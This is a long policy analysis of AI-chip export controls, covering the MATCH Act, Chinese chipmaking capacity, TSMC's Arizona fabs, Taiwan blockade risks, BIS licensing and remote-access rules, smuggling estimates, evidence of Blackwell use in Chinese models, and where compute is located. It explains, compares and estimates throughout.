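A ban on servicing affects the machines that China already has. Toolmakers keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the American newsletter ChinaTalk. The American companies KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are not allowed to do this work at advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still are. Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the affected machines would stop working within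 a year without this help.

The author doubts that the fabs would stop entirely. ASML and Tokyo Electron's engineers in China are mostly Chinese and could go to work for the fabs. Parts are harder to replace. A DUV machine needs a new laser from time to time, normally from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might supply one instead, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry.

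The effect of a servicing ban would also vary by machine. Chinese companies already make etching and deposition machines at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though these may be slower and too few to replace all the foreign ones at once. They have no comparable lithography machine. The ban would therefore do the most damage if it kept lasers and optical parts out of China, and much less if it only sent foreign engineers home.

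### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the American rules, including those on servicing. Its supporters in Congress think both governments have had enough time to do so voluntarily. They also think it is unfair that American toolmakers lose service income that their foreign competitors can still earn.

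The bill has changed several times. An April version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would give officials 90 days to list the machines that China cannot match and the Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. American diplomats would meanwhile ask allies to restrict sales of the listed machines anywhere in China, block nearly all equipment for the listed fabs and require licences for servicing there. If an ally had not complied after 240 days, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on that ally's exports itself.

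It could do so because the bill claims power over any foreign machine with "more than zero percent" of controlled American content. That is stricter than both the usual American threshold and China's suspended rare-earth rule. The bill also covers foreign machines containing chips presumably made with American technology, which would include almost any modern machine.

A June version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), keeps the 240 days and allows one extension of up to 60 days for allies that are already changing their rules. If the president had signed it on 31 December 2026, the deadline would have been 28 August 2027, or 27 October with the full extension. According to the text, China may use such a delay to stockpile machines. The amendment exempts existing fabs in China whose owners are based elsewhere from the countrywide restrictions,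 which would help companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix. The law would expire after five years.

Congress then attached the bill to the defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on a US senator's website, reported in July that the Senate version would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three measures the last approval they needed.

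The Dutch government has opposed the bill throughout, calling its reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, promised to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

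The Dutch briefly seemed to have gained time. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the proposal was too broad and might be delayed until 2027. The article also reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wanted allies to agree on export restrictions through consultation.

But the defence bill text that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) and House negotiators released on 8 December included the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), said negotiators had softened the act, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can currently buy. The bill is not yet law, but the House could vote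 on it within days.

The threat behind the bill is hard to carry out. ChinaTalk notes that Washington could in theory fine ASML, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. But cutting it off would stop the supply of EUV machines to Intel and to TSMC's fabs in Arizona. The United States therefore lacks a chokepoint over ASML by Fishman's test, because it could not inflict the damage without suffering badly itself. Fines are a more credible threat, and ASML would probably obey the rule to avoid them.

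The United States has tried this with European allies before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk considers the MATCH Act less explosive, because negotiations have gone on for years and the machines matter less to European security than the gas did. The article also suggests that a law would help American negotiators, who could tell Beijing that only Congress can change it. This assumes China would not retaliate over an act of Congress as it would over a presidential decision, which the article also treats as uncertain.

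### What Chinese fabs can make

SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and Huawei produce advanced processors with DUV machines. Rhodium finds that TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nm is over eleven times the two Chinese companies' 7 nm capacity. The difference in computing power is greater, because newer processes put more transistors on each wafer. However, TSMC makes chips for many kinds of customers worldwide, while China reserves almost all its 7 nm capacity for Huawei's phones and Chinese AI chips.

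Rhodium's estimates of Huawei Ascend processors in 2027 range from 1.2 million to more than 6 million, depending on the yield and the share of China's 7 nm capacity used for AI chips. For the low estimate, Rhodium assumes that AI chips get 25 per cent of the capacity and uses the most pessimistic yields. For the high estimate, it assumes that they get 50 per cent and that half the dies work.

The high estimate is five times the low one. Doubling AI's share of capacity explains a factor of two. If Rhodium used the same total capacity in both cases, the remaining factor of 2.5 comes from yield, and its pessimistic yield must be about 20 per cent. In the simple model above, halving the number of defects would account for most of the difference in yield. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how well SMIC's engineers control their process, which outsiders find hard to observe.

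Even 6 million Ascends would be modest beside Nvidia's output. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025, and TSMC has been expanding its capacity since then. Huawei's Ascend 910C does about a third as many calculations per second as a Blackwell chip, according to published specifications. If the 2027 processors were no better, the Chinese range would equal about 0.4 to 2 million Blackwells, although Huawei's newer designs should narrow the gap.

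Memory may limit China more than processors do. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the leading Chinese maker of working memory, planned to mass-produce HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory, in 2026, but Rhodium calls its ability to deliver unproven. SK Hynix began making HBM3 in 2022 and has since introduced two newer generations.

CXMT is doing much better in ordinary memory, where it is only two or three years behind. Its share of world capacity has risen from 10 per cent to more than 16 per cent since 2024. The AI boom helped, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron moved production to HBM, and the resulting shortage of ordinary memory raised CXMT's income. CXMT can now use the profits from this shift by allied firms to pay for its own work on HBM. It also raised money in a share offering in July 2026.

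Despite the controls, a fab in a trusted state can also supply a banned buyer if it does not know who will use its chips. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese customer, Sophgo, after investigators found that a Huawei AI processor contained a chip matching one Sophgo had ordered.

China is strongest in older chips, which the controls mostly don't cover. Its share of world production of these chips rose from about 17 per cent in 2015 to 32 per cent in 2023 and 40 per cent in 2025, and Rhodium expects it to have about half of the capacity by 2030. Older chips make up nearly 90 per cent of all chips sold. A humanoid robot may need around a thousand of them, and data centres need them to manage power. The Nexperia dispute showed how quickly a shortage can stop a factory.

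### Restriction and substitution

Supporters of the controls point to lithography. SMIC has been unable to move far beyond 7 nm without a large share of its chips being defective, while TSMC began mass-producing 2 nm chips in late 2025. Critics point to the machines China has learned to make. Naura, a Chinese company that makes nearly every kind of chip-making machine except lithography, overtook Tokyo Electron and KLA in late 2025 to become the third-largest supplier of such machines in China.

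The sales trends support the critics. Chinese suppliers have only about a quarter of their home market, but they would catch up with foreign suppliers there in a little over three years if all companies followed the trends that Rhodium found among the largest ones. This estimate is rough because fast growth usually slows and lithography would take much longer.

China wanted its own chipmaking machines long before the 2022 export controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and published targets for domestic production a year later. But its fabs preferred proven foreign machines, and it had been hard to change that with subsidies alone. The controls changed the fabs' behaviour, because a fab that fears losing its supplier has a reason to accept a worse domestic machine and help the maker improve it.

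Export restrictions probably speed up China's replacement of foreign machines in etching and deposition, where Chinese makers were already close and mainly needed customers. They hold China back much more in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which requires light sources, mirrors and control systems that took ASML and its suppliers decades to develop. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

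If these dates are roughly right, the controls have given the allies several more years in which China can make only a limited number of advanced processors. The value of that time depends partly on whether the allies use it to move their own production out of China's reach.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 as a $12 billion project. By March 2025 it had raised the plan to $165 billion, covering six fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. The US government had promised the company up to $6.6 billion in grants.

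| Arizona fab | Process | Volume production in Arizona | Same process in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Late 2024 | 2022 |
| Second | 3 nm | Planned for 2027 | Late 2022 |
| Third | 2 nm and its successor | Planned for the end of the decade | 2 nm since late 2025 |

The first Arizona fab's technology is good enough for current AI chips, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made there. The fab can make an estimated 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, roughly 2 per cent of the 1.4 million or so that TSMC can make across all its fabs. Its share of advanced chips is higher, because the total includes many older ones. TSMC expects about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2 nm and better to be in Arizona once the whole site is complete, which would still leave most of it in Taiwan.

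Chips cost more to make in America, but this matters little for AI chips. Lisa Su, head of the chip designer AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5 and 20 per cent more than those from Taiwan. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and yields 29 good dies, or about $690 each. A 20 per cent increase adds $138 per die, or $276 for an accelerator with two dies. If the accelerator sells for $30,000, that is less than 1 per cent of its price. The increase would be a bigger problem for makers of cheap phones.

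Packaging is a more serious limitation. The first Blackwell wafers from the Arizona fab still had to go to Taiwan for TSMC to join the processors to their memory. The American company Amkor is building a large packaging plant nearby, due to start production in 2028, and TSMC plans its own. Until such plants open, a processor made in Arizona can depend on Taiwan almost as much as one made in Taiwan.

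Taiwan also has reasons to keep the best technology at home. Many Taiwanese believe the world's need for their fabs gives other countries a reason to defend the island, an idea known as the "silicon shield". Officials have said TSMC's foreign plants should stay about two generations behind its most advanced process. Much of the company's research and many of its most experienced engineers remain in Taiwan, so the Arizona fabs would eventually fall further behind if they lost contact with Taiwan.

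### The trade deal and the stake in Intel

Washington has tried to speed up the move with tariffs. Under a trade deal announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees. The United States lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent.

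The deal also links duty-free chip imports to construction. While a Taiwanese company is building an American fab, it can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the special tariff on semiconductors. Once the fab is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times the new capacity. For a fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, the allowance would be 50,000 during construction and 30,000 afterwards. A company that wants to keep importing as much tariff-free as before therefore has to start another fab.

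Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the aim was to bring 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible. Cheng's doubts are reasonable, because a fab relies on hundreds of suppliers that took decades to gather around it. The deal makes investment more attractive but cannot greatly shorten the time it takes to train engineers or build chemical plants.

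The other American approach is to support a domestic competitor. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grant money it had already awarded the company but not yet paid. Intel is the only American company that develops its own leading-edge manufacturing processes, and it makes its most advanced chips in Arizona.

The shareholding gives Washington little direct control. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its manufacturing business. The warrant discourages Intel from selling its fabs, but neither it nor the shares bring in customers. Intel needs large orders from companies such as Nvidia to pay for new processes, and those companies want proof that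 it can deliver before they leave TSMC. New refineries have much the same difficulty winning their first buyers.

### If Taiwan were cut off

Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Natural gas generates more than 40 per cent of its electricity, and the law requires gas importers to keep only about 11 days' supply in reserve. Chips usually leave by air, so a purely naval blockade by China would threaten the fabs' power and chemicals before it stopped their exports. The government could ration electricity, burn more coal and give the fabs priority, but the fabs could not run normally for long. A blockade would also hurt China, whose electronics factories buy large numbers of Taiwanese chips.

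The 2026 war with Iran exposed a smaller version of the same weakness. Qatar had been supplying about a third of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas and a similar share of the world's helium. Its ships have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which was closed for several weeks. Fabs use helium to cool wafers inside their machines. Liquid helium usually boils away in its containers within about six weeks, so companies cannot keep large stocks for long.

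The closure therefore disrupted supplies of gas and helium, but it is not clear that any advanced fab lost output. If Taiwan lost a third of its gas and replaced none of it, an 11-day reserve would last 33 days. It could buy replacement cargoes from Australia or the United States at a higher price. Chipmakers can recycle some of their helium and buy more from American producers. A full blockade of Taiwan would stop all of these imports.

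A blockade would affect the stages of chip-making very differently.

| Stage | What would remain outside Taiwan | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Design software and lithography | Nearly everything | Taiwanese parts for some machines |
| Wafers and photoresist | Japanese, South Korean and European producers | Some Taiwanese wafers |
| Advanced processors | TSMC in Arizona, Samsung, Intel | Most of the world's capacity |
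| HBM | Factories in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan's competitors in the region and the United States | Micron's Taiwanese output and TSMC's base chips for HBM4 |
| Advanced packaging | Amkor, Samsung, Intel | Most of the capacity for AI processors |
| AI servers | Taiwanese firms' plants in Mexico, the United States and elsewhere | Many boards and components |

The scarcest input would again limit output. South Korean factories could keep making memory, but there would be few processors to use it with. Packaging capacity outside Taiwan would limit how many finished processors Arizona's factories could supply. Samsung and Intel could take over some of TSMC's customers, but redesigning the chips would take a year or more, and neither company has enough spare capacity to replace TSMC.

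During a blockade of Taiwan, AI companies could still train and serve models on the processors in their existing data centres. They would mainly lose the ability to expand or to replace broken equipment. Chinese fabs would continue to produce Ascend processors if they had enough memory and could keep their machines working. A long blockade would therefore reduce the lead in compute that the allies' controls on chipmaking machines are meant to protect.

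## Who may buy AI chips

American rules limit which AI chips China can buy and, since November 2026, which it can rent, while separate controls on chip-making machines limit what it can make for itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, administers the rules on buying and renting. They cover nearly every advanced AI processor in the world, so they also affect how much compute America's partners can have.

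### One order, four tests

If a cloud company in Malaysia orders 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 processors, the seller has to check the chips' performance, the destination, the buyer's headquarters and ultimate owner, and the end use.

BIS measures performance by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it is half as fast and gets the same score. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is about 2,370.

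Data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more have been controlled since 2023. Chips with lower scores can also need a licence if they pack a lot of performance into a small area, which stops designers from avoiding the limit by splitting one large processor into several small ones. In January 2026, BIS added a second pair of limits for sales to China: a score of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

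| Chip | Score | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position against the 2026 limits for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | Below both |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Below both |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Just below both |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Above both |

The bandwidth limit corrects a weakness in the score. When a model generates text, the processor often spends more time waiting for data than calculating, so the score understates how well the H20 can do this work.

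The H200s in the Malaysian order are far above the 4,800 threshold, so whether they need a licence depends on the destination. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), such chips need a licence for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and for two wider groups of countries that include the Gulf states and Kazakhstan. On 19 November 2026 BIS added Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the shipment.

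If the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, the seller needs a licence wherever the servers are going. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that BIS introduced this test in November 2023 and confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied. A Chinese company may be able to get a licence for H200s in Shanghai, even though by default BIS refuses a licence for the same chips at the company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

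The last test concerns who will use the servers. The seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give Chinese companies access to chips with a combined score above 12 million. The order's 800 chips have a combined score of about 12.7 million, so the seller would need a licence if it knew that all of them would be rented to a Chinese AI developer. An order of 94 servers instead of 100 would fall just below the threshold, although BIS adds together the scores of data centres that share work over a network.

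### American law and Taiwanese chips

TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, and many of them never enter the United States. BIS regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to a foreign-made product if the product itself, or the essential equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software.

The ordinary content test is based on how much of a product's value is American, while the foreign direct product rule is based on how the product was made, so it can cover a chip with no American parts. Because leading fabs use American machines and design software, the rule covers practically every advanced processor. After Washington applied a version of it to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking the company's orders.

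Chip factories and packaging companies must also help enforce the controls. A regulation by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) requires them to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre processors unless they have evidence to the contrary. It came soon after TSMC was found to have unknowingly made a chip for Huawei. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption if the chip's designer is in a country subject to a licence requirement.

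The rule works because TSMC would lose far more from being cut off from American machines than from turning away a customer. The rule has little power over a Chinese fab that has already lost access to those machines and is replacing them with Chinese ones.

### From two conditions to three tiers

The October 2022 controls applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were as fast as its restricted chips at arithmetic but had slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about links. Nvidia then produced the H20, with a performance score just below 2,400, the threshold for the lower band of the new controls.

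These early rules were mainly about China. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 covered the whole world. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes its global licence requirement for advanced chips and its controls on the weights of closed models. The framework placed 18 close allies in the first tier, with few limits. Countries under an arms embargo, including China, were in the third tier and could expect to be refused licences, and all other countries were in the second.

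A second-tier country could import chips with a combined score of 790 million by the end of 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A separate exception let a single buyer order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using up the national allowance. Approved American cloud companies could also place chips in second-tier countries outside the allowance. Local companies had to qualify separately for each country.

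India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates therefore had practical reasons to object, as well as wounded pride. The American company xAI already had 100,000 H100s at one site in Memphis in late 2024, twice the basic allowance for the whole of India. Indian and Emirati companies wanted to build on that scale, and the exemption for American cloud companies gave those competitors an advantage in India and the UAE. Singapore had worked closely with the US military for decades and earned much of its income as a technology hub, so a cap on chip imports threatened its business and its standing. Seventeen EU countries were also in the second tier, which divided the EU's single market.

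The framework's defenders reasonably worried that chips sold without limits in second-tier countries could end up serving Chinese companies. But a national ceiling restricts honest buyers along with dishonest ones. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the framework, BIS said it would not enforce it. BIS formally repealed the rules only in November 2026.

Its replacement names five risky countries instead of ranking every country. The change helps India, which needs no general licence, but not the Emirates, Qatar or Singapore. Singapore's case is awkward for Pax Silica because the country signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, the same date as the press release for the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule describes the risk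 of diversion through the five countries as "unacceptable", so a country can be a trusted partner in Pax Silica without being a trusted destination for chips.

### Selling to China again

US policy on selling AI chips to China has changed several times. In April 2025 Washington began requiring licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell China their much more powerful H200 and MI325X chips for a 25 per cent fee, according to Pillsbury.

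The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau now judges applications for chips below the two new limits individually, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. An exporter must show that its sales will not delay chips for American customers, and its total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. A laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

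Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that Washington simultaneously raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range. Chips made in Taiwan must pass through American customs for testing on their way to China, so the government can collect its share as an import duty.

*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would ship no more of them, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). The licensing policy is still in force, but Nvidia was its main user. Congress is also moving to ban sales of Blackwell chips to China, in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act.

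### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use chips over a network that it could not legally import. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). This made sense when cloud computing mostly meant renting ordinary servers. By 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal, a data centre in Malaysia was installing about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Their combined score would be roughly 1.3 billion, more than a hundred times the new limit.

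The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of this gap. A data centre that already provides that much compute to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions or tighter licensing. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

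An exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees, could weaken the rule. The same chips can switch from training a recommender to training a language model within a day, and some companies, such as ByteDance, train both. A data-centre owner would have to monitor its customers' work fairly closely to tell which they were training.

How the rule was written also suggests disagreement inside the government. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Morrison Foerster finds some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge. BIS is accepting public comments until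 19 January and could still change the threshold.

### How many chips get through

Smugglers generally buy chips through companies in third countries, lie about who will use them and then send them on. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to route servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors did not name Supermicro in the case. A second case that month involved an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

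Governments in South-East Asia have also acted against suspected chip smuggling. Singapore charged three men with fraud in March 2025, in cases that local media linked to Nvidia chips for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to the OECD (2026).

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the American research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of how much AI compute has been smuggled into China. Epoch estimates that the chips smuggled in by the end of 2025 had the same total computing speed as 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The equivalent of 660,000 H100s would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

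Epoch used two methods to reach this figure. It added up alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100s, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The methods gave middle estimates of 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

The main unknown is what share of the smuggling investigators find. Assuming every alleged chip reached China, the total would be about 350,000 H100s if investigators had caught 80 per cent of the trade, and 2.8 million if they had caught 10 per cent. Epoch thinks any rate between those two is possible. Its final estimate of the total has a narrower range, partly because it discounts some allegations and averages in the sales method.

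Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the chips alleged to have reached China. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege that servers worth $510 million reached China, though they appear to believe that much more did. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, but the missing processors are not necessarily in China. House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

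Earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch based its sales method on the CNAS model.

Customs records provide a more independent check on estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the missing $3.2 billion were spent on the same mix of servers as in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100s. A gap this large makes the lowest estimates of smuggling harder to believe, although countries often record the same trade differently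 for innocent reasons, especially when goods only pass through a port.

### Traces of Blackwell in Chinese models

In November 2026 the researcher Will DePue published evidence that Chinese developers were using restricted chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examines the published parameters of open-weight models. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers. The order in which a chip generates these numbers depends on how many processor cores it has, and training leaves traces of them. DePue looked for the starting values and chip layouts that would reproduce those traces.

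Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026, matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies matched the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H800. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. The six Blackwell matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. In a search of this size, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations, and the six models' strongest matches ranged from 49 to 1,385.

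The evidence is strong about which chips the developers used to start the models. It is less direct about training, which could in principle have happened on other hardware, and it does not show where the chips were. A developer that rented Blackwells in Malaysia before 19 November may have broken no law, so the findings do not confirm Epoch's smuggling estimate. They do make it hard to argue that the controls kept Blackwells away from China's leading developers.

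DePue estimates that each model needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. About 330 are enough to reach the new limit on remote access, so the rule would cover runs of this size. But even the largest run needed only a tiny fraction of the chips that Epoch thinks smugglers have delivered. Export controls can limit how many experiments China's developers run and how many users they serve, but they cannot realistically stop China from training one good model.

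### Location checks

BIS has few ways to check where a chip is after its sale. Some members of Congress want chips to have location verification, and the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require it for restricted chips. In the simplest design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply.

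Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives t milliseconds after a server's request is at most 100 × t kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. Its owner could delay the reply, which would make the chip seem further away, but could not speed it up.

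A location check would make it harder to move a batch of servers unnoticed, as long as nobody can extract the key from a chip. It would not prevent remote rental, because a rented chip stays at its declared location. Foreign buyers may also distrust a feature that reports to an American company. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any.

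### Dependence or a gift

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that Washington should sell them enough chips to get them "addicted". Most AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of it. Nvidia's sales also take orders away from Huawei, which needs customers to improve its products.

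Four leading Chinese developers used Blackwells for their new models when they could get them, so the dependence is real. But Washington was trying to keep those chips from them at the time, so legal sales were not needed to preserve their preference for Nvidia. Beijing can also limit the dependence by discouraging purchases, as it did with the H20. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reports that a growing number of Chinese laboratories are trying domestic chips for the earlier phases of training. They were doing so in June 2026, when Nvidia could still sell them H200s.

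Opponents argue that selling China chips such as the H200 gives it what it lacks most, advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of this memory. Epoch estimates that black-market chips sell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, which suggests that chips are scarce in China.

Nvidia's H200 sales to China would matter much more if Chinese fabs struggled to make AI chips of their own. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, last quarter's sales come to 80,000 H200s, or 320,000 a year. These would do as much arithmetic as about 420,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which is a third of Rhodium's low estimate of Chinese production in 2027 but only 7 per cent of its high one.

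The argument about scarcity is stronger than the argument about dependence in China's case, at least until Chinese fabs can produce enough chips and memory. The argument about dependence works better for countries such as India, Malaysia and Brazil, whose governments are not determined to replace American chips but might buy Chinese ones if Washington made Nvidia's too hard to get. Huawei has few chips to offer them now, because Chinese customers want nearly all it can make. Strict licensing of exports to these countries therefore costs the United States little business today, but could cost it much more once Huawei has chips to export.

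## Where AI data centres are built and who controls them

A company with AI chips and permission to use them still needs a data centre with enough electricity. Most AI data centres are in the United States, where electricity is running short and local opposition is growing. Other countries want more of them, partly for the income and partly because a government has some power over any data centre on its territory. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in pursuing them. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres there.

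### Compute by country and by owner

| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of known AI clusters | 2025 | About 75 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Computing power acquired since 2022, by location | October 2026 | 72 per cent | About 10 per cent |
| Computing power added in six months, by location | First half of 2026 | 78 per cent | Not reported |
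| Computing power by owner | End of 2025 | 71 per cent for five companies alone | Just over 5 per cent |

The 2025 figures come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The paper puts the European Union's share below 5 per cent. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory but had no publicly known major AI cluster in operation. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as a minimum, because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

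Epoch AI avoided part of this problem in October 2026 by using customs records to follow the chips, nearly all of which pass through Taiwan for packaging. Its estimate for China includes Chinese-made chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports two more figures from the study: the American share of new compute in early 2026, and China's share of the world's AI chips by number, about 18 per cent. If those chips provide 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

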